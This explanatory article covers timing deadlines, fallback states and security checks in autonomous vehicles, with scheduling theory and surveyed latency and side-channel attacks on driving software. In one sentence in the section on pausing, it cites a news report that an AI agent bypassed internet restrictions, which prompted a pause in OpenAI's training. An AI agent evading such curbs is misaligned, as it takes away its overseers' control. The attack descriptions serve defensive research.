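# Real-time deadlines and security in autonomous vehicles and other safety-critical AI

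## Why a moving vehicle cannot simply be switched off

A real-time system is a computer system whose output counts as correct only if it arrives by a deadline. Driverless cars, aircraft flight controllers and cardiac pacemakers are all real-time systems, because each controls a physical process that continues whether or not the computer responds. A car at speed keeps moving while its software waits for an input, and a heart needs its next beat on time.

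Machines that cannot safely be switched off while running are hard to secure. When the operators of an office network suspect a break-in, they usually disconnect the affected computers, inspect them, install corrected software and restart. Each step takes a computer out of service for anywhere from seconds to hours, which an office can usually tolerate. A car on a motorway must first find somewhere to stop, and it relies on the suspect software to do so. How much security work is possible depends on how quickly the machine must respond and what state it can fall back to if it fails to respond in time.

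### One cycle of a driving system

A driving system repeats the same loop many times a second. Sensors measure the surroundings. Perception software, today mostly neural networks, turns the measurements into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Localization software works out where the vehicle is. Planning software computes a path, and control software converts the path into commands for the steering, brakes and motor.

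The sensors run at different rates. Cameras typically deliver 30 to 60 images a second, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) 10 to 20 sweeps and radar 10 to 30 readings, according to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025). Software that combines these streams has to align their timestamps, buffer data that arrives early and interpolate, and each step can add delay. The delay also varies, because a crowded street gives the lidar software more points to process than an empty one.

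Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe the timing of one configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The localization chain has a deadline of 20 milliseconds (ms). In parallel, a timer starts object detection and tracking every 100 ms. Both chains feed the planner, and a control stage on a 30 ms timer sends commands to the actuators. A control command can therefore be on time and still rely on a list of objects that is 100 ms old. Yano and Azumi treat correct timing as a property of the whole path from sensor to actuator, because every component can meet its own deadline while the total delay is still too long.

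A deadline is the latest time by which a task must finish. The worst-case execution time is the longest time a piece of code can take on given hardware. Slack is the time left between a task's completion and its deadline, and any security check that runs during driving has to fit into it. In *Beyond Planning* (2026), which tests a neural driving controller at 20 cycles a second, each cycle has a budget of 50 ms. Perception takes about 16 ms and the fast control step less than 0.5 ms, so some 33 ms remain. (These are typical times. The worst case would leave less.)

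Some systems have no slack. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a road test of DriveVA, a large neural driving model that had 1.2 seconds to supply each plan to a separate controller. The model's median computing time met this deadline when the vehicle was parked. On the road, the median end-to-end delay over 622 plans was 1.50 seconds, and the two controllers tested each missed the deadline in a fifth of their steps. Timing only the neural network can therefore make a vehicle appear to have slack when it has none.

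A deadline is hard if missing it counts as a failure, as in electronic flight controls, and soft if a late answer only loses some of its value, as in a hotel booking system. Driving software fits neither category well, because missing a deadline counts as a failure but nobody can guarantee that the software will always meet its deadlines. According to Yano and Azumi, this is because execution time on processors with several cores and graphics accelerators varies widely with the scene, the state of the hardware and whatever else is running. A fixed worst-case figure is therefore far too pessimistic for everyday use, while the longest time seen in testing plus a margin may still be below the true worst case. Rare misses will happen, and the Autoware configuration handles them with an emergency stop. The stop relies on duplicate copies of parts of the localization, planning and control software.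 Some copies run on the same computer and others on a second electronic control unit (ECU), one of the small computers in a vehicle that run functions such as steering or braking.

### What a delay costs in metres

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers while nothing happens, and the second is the braking itself. The table assumes hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared.

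| | 50 km/h | 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance, no delay | 12 m | 58 m |
| Added by 100 ms | 1.4 m | 3.1 m |
| Added by 200 ms | 2.8 m | 6.1 m |
| Added by 1.5 s | 21 m | 46 m |
| Added by 5 s | 69 m | 153 m |

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h detects an obstacle at exactly its braking distance of 12 m. If it brakes immediately, it stops just short. If it brakes 100 ms late, it loses a metre or so and hits the obstacle at √(2a·v·t), or about 17 km/h, where a is the braking deceleration, v the initial speed and t the delay. At 110 km/h, with the obstacle again at the car's braking distance, the same delay leads to an impact at about 25 km/h. Braking removes a good deal of speed in the last few metres, so a small loss of distance raises the impact speed more than intuition suggests.

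Five seconds would be a quick restart for most computers, but at 110 km/h the car travels about 153 m in that time with nobody steering. That is more than two and a half times its full braking distance.

The formula assumes that the brakes reach full force at once and that the road is level. More importantly, it leaves out the fact that a delay does harm only if the vehicle needed to do something during it. On an empty, straight road, losing a tenth of a second may do no harm. Designers cannot count on an empty road, so they look for the shortest time in which a fault could lead to harm.

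### The fault-tolerant time interval

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time between a fault and the first possible hazardous event if nothing is done. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) states that the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than this interval. Spreading a function over many electronic control units (ECUs) uses up more of the available time because each link adds delay. Moving everything to one central computer saves time but creates a single point of failure.

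The start of the interval is easy to record, but its end, the onset of the hazard, is harder to determine. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) note in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* that current practice relies on subjective judgement. They propose calculating a hazard score between 0 and 100 from quantities such as proximity, relative speed and road conditions, then injecting faults and timing how long the score takes to cross a threshold. The shortest time for each hazard becomes its interval. People still choose the threshold, so the method still depends on judgement, but it makes that judgement explicit and repeatable.

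*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) analyses a highly automated driving system that BMW was already testing on roads. If a component fails, the system must activate a working fallback within 200 ms, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 6 m. Another safety goal is that the driving function must never switch off falsely. The time allowed for that fault is 0 ms, because a wrongly deactivated driving function counts as a hazard from the first instant.

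### What a machine can fall back to

Whether switching off is safe depends on the machine being controlled. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) report in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz classified real-time systems on this basis. A fail-safe design is possible if the system can detect a failure and quickly reach a safe state, which is a state of the controlled object rather than of the computer.

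A train usually has a safe stopped state, because it can brake to a standstill and stay there while the signalling system keeps other trains away. An aircraft has no such state in the air, so its flight controls must keep working until it lands. An inactive pacemaker endangers a patient whose heart depends on it, so the device must fall back to another rhythm, such as the simple backup pacing mode that one pacemaker firmware update relied on. A car is an intermediate case between the train and the aircraft. It can stop, but stopping takes several seconds of working brakes and steering, and its safety then partly depends on where it stops.

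A fail-safe system is designed to switch off or stop when something fails, while a fail-operational system is designed to keep working, perhaps in a reduced way. Stolte and colleagues reserve "fail-operational" for systems that keep their full nominal performance after a failure, and call those that continue safely with reduced performance "fail-degraded". They also tie each label to a particular combination of faults, since a system may tolerate the loss of one motor but not two.

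Their example is a car with electronic steering, in which two motors push the same steering rack. If motor A develops a fault, it stops applying torque, so the motor itself is fail-safe. If motor B alone can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational; if B can supply only part of it, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. A part may therefore switch itself off as long as something else takes over its work.

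The BMW system applies the same idea to the whole driving task. As Schmid and colleagues explain, the driver of a partly automated car supervises constantly and can take over, so the automation can shut down when it fails. At higher levels of automation, nobody is watching the road all the time, so BMW's design has two channels, each with its own sensors, computers, brakes and power steering. Switching logic spread over several ECUs activates whichever channel still works. Only the motor has no duplicate, because a car that loses propulsion just slows down. After a switch, the system has a limited period in which to end the drive. It must decelerate and ask the driver to take over, and if the driver does not respond in time, it carries out an emergency manoeuvre such as braking.

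When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it tries to reach a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. Stolte and colleagues point out that this condition is not necessarily safe, because it is whatever state the vehicle's safety mechanisms lead to, and the remaining risk may still exceed what society accepts. Other road users also have to cope with the stationary vehicle, as happened when robotaxis halted in traffic.

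Regulators are still working on the wording of the fallback rules. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles in June 2026, and they should enter into force in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)*, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, would amend one of the two parallel texts by replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", a weaker term. In April 2026 the engineering body SAE had proposed revising the rules on reporting failures to reach that condition. Its rationale, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), was that the text required no report when a vehicle reached the condition but stopped in an unsafe place, which the regulation did not define.

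### Three meanings of "pause"

People who propose to pause an automated vehicle may have very different things in mind.

When a vehicle skips a control cycle, it keeps executing its last command, which becomes more out of date as the vehicle moves. At 20 cycles a second, one skipped cycle keeps the old command in force for an extra 50 ms, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 0.7 m. How many cycles a system can skip depends on which part of the loop stops. At least in the system *Beyond Planning* tested, perception could be delayed much longer than control. When *Beyond Planning* slowed perception to five updates a second and held each command until the next update, driving performance collapsed. Performance hardly changed when the fast control step kept running between updates.

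A moving vehicle takes seconds to stop, and during that time it must detect what is behind and beside it, steer to a suitable place and brake. If someone orders the stop because the software may be compromised, that same software or a trustworthy backup must still carry it out.

A fleet withdrawn between trips can stay out of service for hours or weeks. Because the vehicles are parked, no real-time deadline applies, and engineers can inspect, patch and restart them much as they would any other computer. Passengers lose the service and the operator loses revenue. In its September 2026 pause, OpenAI said it would halt training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. No vehicle's motion depended on the computing that the pause interrupted.

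### Where safety and security requirements collide

Security engineers usually group their goals under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, such as a car's cryptographic keys or recordings of its passengers. Integrity means that data and commands are unaltered, so that a command to brake is the one the driving software issued. Availability means that a system responds when it is needed. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) attaches such goals to individual assets in a vehicle's design. The importance of each goal can differ greatly between parts. A leaked recording is a serious matter, but a missing steering command might cause a crash.

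Safety and security often conflict. Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues give the example of a password on medical records, which protects the patient's data but hinders access during an emergency. Sensors that let engineers monitor the safety of a power plant over a network also give hackers more ways in.

Safety and security requirements for the same component may contradict each other, and Schmidt, Dannebaum and colleagues (2024) consider them especially hard to reconcile where availability is a major safety goal. Their SAE paper, *Cybersecurity in the Context of Fail-Operational Systems*, covers highly automated vehicles, whose steering and braking must remain available after a failure, if only in a degraded form or for a limited time, because no attentive driver is ready to take over. These vehicles also have more and more outside connections, partly to entertain passengers who no longer drive,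 and they must be protected because each connection brings security risks that can become safety risks. Schmidt and colleagues offer some possible answers, but they present the matter as unsettled and call for discussion across the industry.

Suppose a security monitor detects suspicious messages from the ECU that plans the car's path. To protect integrity, it should cut that ECU off. If the alarm is false, the monitor has deactivated a healthy driving function, for which the BMW safety goals set a tolerance of 0 ms. If the monitor waits for more evidence and the alarm is real, it uses up part of the 200 ms the goals allow for the fallback to take over. If the car is already running on its fallback channel, there may be nothing left to switch to.

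Redundancy, the standard protection against component failure, helps less against an attacker. Schmid and colleagues assume that the two channels in their design fail independently, and they make preventing dependent failures a condition of the design. Two power supplies seldom break in the same second by chance, but the same malicious message can compromise both computers if they run the same flawed library. Car makers also commonly design for one fault at a time, as Stolte and colleagues observe. A car may therefore be fail-operational for each individual fault on its engineers' list and still have no safe response to an attack that causes two of them at once.

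## What theory says about the time left for security checks

A program that monitors a vehicle's driving software for signs of attack often shares a processor with that software. Engineers therefore need to know whether every driving task will still meet its deadline when the monitor is running, and how long the monitor will take. They can calculate both using scheduling theory, provided its assumptions hold.

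### Response-time analysis

Many real-time operating systems use fixed-priority scheduling. Each task has a permanent rank, and the processor always runs the highest-ranked task that is ready, interrupting a lower-ranked one if necessary. Under the common rate-monotonic rule, tasks that repeat more often rank higher.

The worst moment for a task to become ready is when all higher-ranked tasks become ready too. Its response time, from becoming ready to finishing, is then

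R_i = C_i + Σ_j ⌈R_i/T_j⌉·C_j

where R_i is the worst-case response time of task i and C_i its worst-case execution time. The sum runs over every task j with a higher priority than i. T_j is the period of task j, meaning the shortest time between two of its starts, and C_j is its worst-case execution time. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, so ⌈R_i/T_j⌉ counts how often task j can start while task i is unfinished. Because R_i appears on both sides, engineers begin with R_i = C_i, work out the right-hand side and feed the result back in until it stops changing. If the final value is no greater than the deadline, the task always finishes in time.

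Suppose one processor core runs three driving tasks, each of which must finish before it is next due to start. Engineers want to add a lowest-priority integrity check, which compares part of the software in memory with a known good copy.

| Task | Execution time | Period and deadline | Worst-case response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 ms | 10 ms | 2 ms |
| Perception | 20 ms | 50 ms | 26 ms |
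| Planning | 25 ms | 100 ms | 83 ms |
| Integrity check | 10 ms | 100 ms | 95 ms |

The calculation for the check starts with the check's own running time of 10 ms. Each driving task can start once in that time, which adds 2 + 20 + 25 ms and brings the total to 57 ms. In 57 ms, control can start six times and perception twice, which raises the total to 87 ms. Repeating the calculation gives 93 ms, then 95 ms, then 95 ms again. If all four tasks start together, the driving tasks fill the first 83 ms. The check then runs for 7 ms, pauses for 2 ms while control runs, and completes its last 3 ms at 95 ms.

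An attacker can exploit that short interruption. *Exploring Opportunistic Execution for Integrating Security into Legacy Hard Real-Time Systems* (Hasan, Mohan and colleagues, 2016) describes a scan of the process table, the operating system's list of running programs. If another task interrupts the scan halfway, malicious code can alter an entry that the scan has already checked. The scan then resumes where it left off and may not detect the change in time.

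Engineers could make the security check uninterruptible, but then every other task would have to wait for it to finish. Tasks often finish early, so the 10 ms check may start just before control is due to run. Control would then wait 10 ms and run for 2 ms, finishing after 12 ms and missing its 10 ms deadline, though perception and planning would still meet theirs. Splitting the check into two uninterruptible 5 ms pieces would cut control's worst case to 7 ms, but an attacker could act between the pieces.

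In the worst case, the driving tasks need 20 + 40 + 25 = 85 ms of every 100 ms period. An interruptible check can therefore use at most 15 ms in each period. A check that needed 16 ms would still be unfinished at the 100 ms mark, when all the driving tasks start again. A thorough scan that needs 600 ms of computing would have to be spread over 40 periods, or 4 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 122 m.

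How much processor time engineers can find for security also depends on how exact their test is. A quicker test adds up the tasks' shares of processor time and compares the total with a fixed limit, about 78% for three tasks. The driving tasks in the example use 85%, so this test cannot guarantee even their deadlines. The exact calculation shows that they always finish in time and leave 15% of the processor's time for security.

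### Security tasks in idle time

Hasan and colleagues designed their 2016 method for older systems whose control tasks nobody wants to alter. The security tasks have the lowest priority and run only in the time that the control tasks leave over. The designer gives each security task a desired period and a maximum period, beyond which the check may no longer be effective. An algorithm then looks for periods that fit, maximizing

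Σ_i w_i·(D_i/P_i)

where P_i is the period that security task i actually gets, D_i the period the designer wanted and w_i a weight for the task's importance. A ratio D_i/P_i of 1 means that the check runs as often as the designer wished.

Hasan and colleagues tried this on randomly generated workloads in which the control tasks used 31 to 40% of the processor, a much lighter load than in the example above. They report that the periods came within 20% of the desired values in most cases. But their measure is generous because it divides the gap between the actual and desired periods by the width of the allowed range. Desired periods were 250 to 500 ms and maximum periods were about 5 seconds, so a check that the designer wanted every 375 ms could run only every 1.3 seconds and still count as within 20%.

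They also tested Tripwire, an intrusion detector that compares files with stored clean copies, on real-time Linux. In each of ten runs, they altered a system directory at a random moment. Tripwire detected the change sooner with the optimized period than with the longest allowed period in seven runs. It detected the change later in the other three, which is unsurprising because an infrequent check may happen to run just after an attack. The ten runs show that the method works on a real operating system, but they are too few to estimate how much time it saves.

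Restricting security to idle time protects the driving tasks but weakens the security. In their survey, *SoK*, Hasan, Kashinath and colleagues (2024) name delayed detection as the main limitation of such schemes. Banerjee and Hasan (2026) point out in *REPOSE* that the checks may never run on a heavily loaded processor. Extra cores help to some extent. *Period Adaptation for Continuous Security Monitoring in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2019) addresses multicore processors, and according to the survey, letting security tasks move to whichever core is free speeds up detection but requires more switching between tasks.

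Another option is to raise the priority of the checks when the system detects suspicious behaviour. In *Contego* (Hasan, Mohan and colleagues, 2017), security tasks normally run in idle time but can switch to a higher-priority mode for a limited time. A false alarm causes an unnecessary change of mode, according to the survey.

Banerjee and Hasan instead relax the deadlines by studying "weakly hard" tasks, which can miss up to m of any k consecutive deadlines without making the system unsafe. In the example, the uninterruptible 10 ms check makes at most one control command late each time it runs, or about one in ten. If the car can tolerate that, engineers can use a check that the strict analysis would reject.

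In Banerjee and Hasan's scheme, an anomaly detector flags a task that may be under attack. The scheduler then clears the task's data from the cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data), restarts the task or does both, depending on what the deadlines allow. If there is no time for either, it raises an alarm and leaves the tasks running. On synthetic workloads that used 80% of the processor, they report a "feasibility overhead" of 0.06% with relaxed deadlines and 29% with hard deadlines. They assume that the detector works correctly and that designers already know which missed deadlines the system can tolerate. To know this for a car, designers need evidence about how it behaves when commands arrive late.

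Most of this research focuses on whether a check fits in the time available, and much less of it on whether the check would find an intruder. Five of the six security monitoring papers in Hasan and colleagues' survey treat the check as an abstract block of computing time. How long actual checks take has to be measured. The survey also covers eleven schemes for adding encryption and authentication, of which researchers had implemented only one on a real-time operating system and evaluated the rest in simulation.

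### What a regular schedule gives away

Response-time analysis is possible because tasks repeat at known intervals with known priorities. The same regularity helps an intruder who controls a minor task on the processor. The intruder needs no special privileges, only a clock to record when that task runs and when other tasks interrupt it. In the example, the record would show a 2 ms gap every 10 ms, when control runs, and a much longer gap every 50 ms, when perception runs.

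Chen, Mohan and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel Side-Channel in Real-Time Schedulers*, used such observations to predict when other tasks would next start. They implemented their algorithms on real-time Linux and on FreeRTOS, a small operating system for embedded devices, and used the predictions in two attacks on real hardware. According to the survey, the reconstruction succeeds up to 99% of the time if execution times are fixed. It should be harder for perception software, whose execution time changes with the scene.

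An intruder may not need to run code on the vehicle. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers held a probe near an engine's electronic control unit, worked out the timing of the unit's tasks from its electromagnetic radiation, and deduced the engine's speed.

An intruder who learns from leaked timing when an integrity check will run could defeat it by restoring the original code just beforehand and putting the malicious code back afterwards.

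*TaskShuffler++* (2019) randomizes the order in which tasks run to make the schedule less predictable. *SchedGuard* (2021) keeps untrusted tasks off the processor for a period after a sensitive task has run. A third approach clears shared memory between tasks, but *SchedGuard* describes the overheads as large and the resulting response times as poor. Schedulers that replace fixed priorities with ones that change as deadlines approach can also be attacked. *On Scheduler Side-Channels in Dynamic-Priority Real-Time Systems* (2020) presents one such attack and considers the earlier defences inapplicable to it.

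These defences use the same slack as the checks. In the example, control has 8 ms to spare in each cycle. If a randomizing scheduler sometimes delays control by 5 ms, an uninterruptible check can take at most 3 ms. Hasan and colleagues found no clear metric for the security that randomization adds, so designers cannot easily tell whether it justifies the lost slack.

### Waiting for an answer from elsewhere

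If the vehicle's processor has too little time for a security check, engineers might move the check to a remote server. The vehicle then depends on a network, whose limits are well understood.

Computer scientists have long known from the CAP theorem that when a network splits into parts that cannot communicate, a system spread across those parts must give up either consistency or availability. Consistency here means that all parts agree on shared data. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) replaced the all-or-nothing split with a measured delay. Lee, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems*, applied the result, which they call the CAL theorem, to systems with deadlines:

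A_i = max(O_i, max_j (L_ij − C_ij))

Here A_i is the unavailability of computer i, which is the longest time it takes to respond to an outside event such as a sensor reading. C_ij is the inconsistency, or how far out of date i's information from computer j may be. L_ij is the latency, the time from an event at j until i receives the news, and it includes computing time, network delay and any disagreement between the two clocks. O_i is the time for which i must hold back its own inputs so that it handles events in the right order. (The symbols A, C and L have different meanings here from those in the earlier formulas.)

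Suppose a car asks a remote server to approve each manoeuvre, the answer takes 200 ms and O_i is zero. If the car requires an approval that reflects the current situation, it acts 200 ms late. If it accepts an approval based on information 150 ms old, it waits only 50 ms. If it accepts information 200 ms old, it doesn't have to wait, but the situation may have changed since. When the connection fails, L_ij has no upper limit, so either the wait or the age of the information grows without limit. Even a working connection can be slow. Lee and colleagues note that delays on wide-area networks can reach tens of seconds.

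Lee and colleagues' first example is a car with both a brake pedal and a camera system that brakes for pedestrians. The braking computer may use camera information up to 10 ms old, and it must respond within 3 ms. Together, image analysis, network delay and clock error may then take at most 13 ms minus the time needed to process the pedal signal. Lee and colleagues conclude that the image analysis almost certainly cannot run in the cloud. The limit is tight even inside the car, because perception in *Beyond Planning* took about 16 ms, which would exceed it even without network delay. Designers could accept older camera information, but Lee and colleagues say the designers would then have to recheck whether the system still does its job safely. If the camera's message is late, the car should respond to the brake pedal anyway.

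In the second example, driverless cars approach a junction where a roadside computer grants each one a time window for crossing. All the cars must agree on who may cross before any of them enters, so if messages are late, the cars should make the opposite choice and wait. Waiting is acceptable because they can stop before the junction.

A vehicle can therefore wait for remote approval before it sets off or while it is stopped somewhere safe, but not while it is braking for a pedestrian. If every command needed remote approval, anyone able to jam the radio link could disable the vehicle. The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and *Maxwait* (2026) presents it as a fundamental limit. Faster networks ease the trade-off but don't remove it. How old the information can safely be is a separate question that depends on the vehicle and the traffic around it.

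### When the execution times are wrong

In the scheduling example, the 15 ms available for security depends on perception never taking more than 20 ms. If perception can take 23 ms, the 10 ms check may miss its deadline. If it can take 28 ms, planning may also miss its deadline, even without the check.

The security check is delayed first because it has the lowest priority. An attacker who slows perception by 3 ms can make the check late while every driving task still finishes on time, so a monitor that only looks for missed driving deadlines would not detect the slowdown.

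Engineers have no reliable upper limit on the running time of neural networks on a shared graphics processor, only the cautious and tested figures that Yano and Azumi describe. By the cautious figure, there may be no time left for a security check. The tested figure leaves some time, but a harder scene can use it up. Völp, Kozhaya and Esteves-Verissimo add in *Facing the Safety-Security Gap in RTES* that software for analysing road scenes needs modern processors, which execute instructions out of order and speculatively. The timing of these processors is largely unpredictable, and careful exploits can make them very slow.

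Völp and colleagues' main concern is that classical analysis assumes natural faults. Safety engineers may accept a dangerous combination of events if it is unlikely to occur in the lifetime of a fleet, but an attacker can cause it on purpose. They call this the "safety-security gap" and argue that it applies to timing as well as to faulty outputs.

Analysts calculate a program's worst-case execution time from the paths it can take through its code. That time may not hold for a compromised program, which can do anything its access rights allow. The operating system can still limit the program's processor time by interrupting it when it has used its share. Völp and colleagues therefore rule out systems that rely on tasks to give up the processor voluntarily. However, interrupting a task does not protect the memory it shares with other tasks.

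One worked example is a shared cache. When one task fills part of the cache, it pushes out other tasks' data, and those tasks slow down because they must fetch the data again from main memory. Analysts can calculate this effect if they know which parts of the cache each task uses. But the operating system can assign the cache only in blocks the size of a memory page. With a common page size of 4,096 bytes and cache lines of 64 bytes, each block covers 64 lines. A task that used two of those lines when engineers analysed it can use all 64 once an attacker controls it. The other tasks may then exceed their calculated worst-case times, even though their code is unchanged.

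Völp and colleagues do not measure how large the effect is under attack. Hasan and colleagues' survey cites an experiment on a four-core Raspberry Pi in which an attack on the shared cache increased execution times up to 346-fold.

Völp and colleagues propose running several copies of each critical task and having them vote, so that healthy copies can outvote a compromised one. A standard voting protocol needs 3f + 1 copies to tolerate f compromised ones. Perception in the example uses 40% of a core, so tolerating one compromised copy would take four copies and 1.6 cores. Protocols that rely on a small trusted component need only 2f + 1 copies, which would be three copies and 1.2 cores. The copies should also differ, so that they do not all share one flaw.

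Voting also takes time. Most voting protocols were designed for systems without deadlines, and Völp and colleagues warn that the worst-case times of a protocol's steps easily add up to an intolerable total. But only a majority of the copies has to finish by the deadline, so one slow copy need not delay the vehicle. They suggest that this could permit less pessimistic response times, but they leave open how to stop the copies from slowing one another down.

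## Experiments on delay and on attacks that cause it

Before engineers relax a deadline or use some of a car's slack for security, they need to know how the car behaves when its commands arrive late. Researchers have studied this by adding delay to simulated cars. Others have shown that an attacker can slow down driving software, which leaves less time for the driving tasks and for any security checks that share their processor.

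### Delay without an attacker

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, drove a virtual car through two towns in the driving simulator CARLA. A single neural network took in each camera image and the car's speed, and directly produced the steering, throttle and brake commands. To imitate a slower computer, they delayed each new command by a fixed time while the car kept executing the previous one. They tested four versions of the network, which differed in image size and retraining method. At each delay, every version drove two routes per town, once each with empty roads, light traffic and heavier traffic, for a total of 12 runs.

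With delays of up to 100 ms, every version completed at least 11 of its 12 runs, and at most three runs included a collision. At 200 ms, no version completed more than one run, and at least 10 of each version's 12 runs included a collision. Weng and Yun place the "cliff" at about 150 ms.

Late steering is a more likely cause of such a sudden change than longer stopping distances. A car that corrects its course late drifts further before the correction takes effect, and then corrects the overshoot late as well. Raising the delay from 100 to 200 ms adds only 1.4 m to the stopping distance at 50 km/h, which is too little to explain the change. With full-size images, the car crossed lane markings about 10 times per run at a delay of 100 ms and about 67 times at 150 ms.

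The 150 ms threshold is specific to this set-up. For delays of up to 50 ms, the network issued a command every 50 ms. For longer delays, Weng and Yun made the interval between commands equal to the delay, so at 200 ms the car received only five commands a second. Each of those commands relied on an image that was 200 ms old when the command took effect and 400 ms old when the next one replaced it. The results therefore don't separate the effect of late commands from that of infrequent ones. A car whose fast control step keeps running between updates, like the system in *Beyond Planning*, may tolerate delays that Weng and Yun's car did not.

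Every command in a run was also late by the same amount, and Weng and Yun leave varying delays to future work. The experiment therefore does not measure how many isolated late commands a car can tolerate, which designers need to know for "weakly hard" deadlines. The result does not contradict BMW's limit of 200 ms for activating a fallback, because that limit applies to a single gap and not to a delay in every command.

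Where on the road the delay occurs also matters. Larger images take longer to process but make traffic lights easier to recognise. Weng and Yun therefore tried a version that used large images near traffic lights and small ones elsewhere.

| Images and delay | Runs completed | Runs with a collision | Red lights run, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 100 ms | 12 of 12 | 3 | 43 |
| Large, 150 ms | 11 of 12 | 7 | 18 |
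| Large near traffic lights (150 ms), small elsewhere (100 ms) | 12 of 12 | 0 | 17 |

The car that switched had the longer delay only near traffic lights, and it had no collisions. Three collisions against none could easily be chance, but seven against none probably isn't. A security check that costs 50 ms might likewise be acceptable on some stretches of road and dangerous on others. (The switch relied on exact distances from the simulator. A real car would need a map of the traffic lights.)

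### Work that grows with the scene

A latency attack makes a system slow, sometimes without making its answers wrong. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys such attacks on driving software and other AI systems. Most of them exploit steps whose workload depends on the content of the input. Many detection networks perform the same calculations for every image, but the software that processes their output has more work to do when they report more objects, so false objects slow it down.

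One such step is a filter called non-maximum suppression. Detectors often propose several overlapping boxes for the same object, and the filter compares the boxes in pairs to remove duplicates. Ten times as many boxes can mean about a hundred times as many comparisons. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reports this quadratic growth once the number of boxes passes a threshold. According to *Overload* (2023), the number of boxes is the main factor in the filter's running time on graphics processors.

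The next step is usually a tracker, which follows each object from one image to the next. It compares every new detection with every object it is following, so 50 detections and 40 tracked objects require 2,000 comparisons. If an object disappears, the tracker keeps a record of it for a while in case it comes back. False objects in one image can therefore slow the tracker for many images afterwards.

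Some experimental cars also combine their own sensor data with data that nearby cars send by radio, which helps them detect objects hidden from view. This is called cooperative perception. A compromised car can send data that makes the receiving car's software propose many false objects.

An attacker may affect these steps by altering the camera data inside the car, projecting light into the scene, sending radio messages or tampering with the network's training. In one projector experiment that Gu and colleagues describe, delays reached 8.1 seconds. None of the perception attacks they compare was fully tested on the road. Most of the evidence comes from recorded images, simulators and computers on a bench.

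### From a slow stage to a late car

SlowTrack, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, overloads the tracker behind a car's camera. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, it made the tracker 454 times slower on average, but the whole camera pipeline only 28.4 times slower. If the stages run one after another, the two figures are related by

K = 1 + f·(k − 1)

where k is the slowdown of the attacked stage, K the slowdown of the whole pipeline and f the share of the pipeline's normal running time that the stage takes up. SlowTrack's figures fit a tracker that normally takes about 6% of the time. The pipeline misses its deadline if

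k > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

where T is its normal running time and D the deadline. Suppose a pipeline normally takes 20 ms and has a deadline of 33 ms. If tracking accounts for half of the 20 ms, an attacker only has to make it 2.3 times slower to cause a miss. If it accounts for a tenth, the attacker has to make it 7.5 times slower.

A late result does not always lead to a crash. In simulations with Baidu's Apollo driving software, the SlowTrack attack caused crashes in about 95% of cases, against about 30% for earlier attacks. On an embedded computer, the survey reports, the attack raised the average number of tracked objects from about 20 to almost 1,700 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 ms. It also cut a standard score for tracking accuracy from 57 to 1. The delay may therefore not account for all the crashes, since a car that relied on such tracks would have had the wrong information even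 without the delay.

The outcome of a delay also depends on the car's fallback. Gu and colleagues point out that in a system designed to stop safely, a similar delay would cause a loss of service instead of a collision. An emergency stop like Autoware's protects passengers by keeping the car from continuing with outdated information, but it also means that anyone who can slow the software down can stop the car.

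### Attacks on detectors without the filter

Newer detectors such as YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR have no duplicate filter, so attacks on the filter don't work on them. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether the lack of a filter also protects the tracker. They used recorded street scenes and an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles. The deadline was 33 ms, the time between images at 30 images a second. The attack altered the images slightly so that the detector reported many false objects. The detector's running time stayed within 1% of normal, but the tracker slowed down.

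The table gives results for YOLOv10 with three trackers. Each cell shows the time within which 99% of images were finished and then the share that missed the deadline. The columns differ in how far the attack could change each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255.

| Tracker | Up to 4 levels | Up to 8 levels | Up to 32 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 6 ms, none late | 10 ms, none late | 40 ms, 62% late |
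| OC-SORT | 12 ms, none late | 26 ms, none late | 109 ms, all late |
| BoT-SORT with motion compensation | 40 ms, 7% late | 43 ms, 12% late | 103 ms, all late |

A change of 4 levels caused almost no delay, so the first column is close to normal operation. BoT-SORT missed some deadlines even then, because it also estimates the camera's movement, which takes a long time however many objects there are. With changes of up to 8 levels, which people cannot see, the other trackers missed no deadlines. The researchers treat the change of 32 levels as a stress test, and its effect ranged from no missed deadlines for YOLO26 with ByteTrack to every deadline missed for YOLOv10 with OC-SORT.

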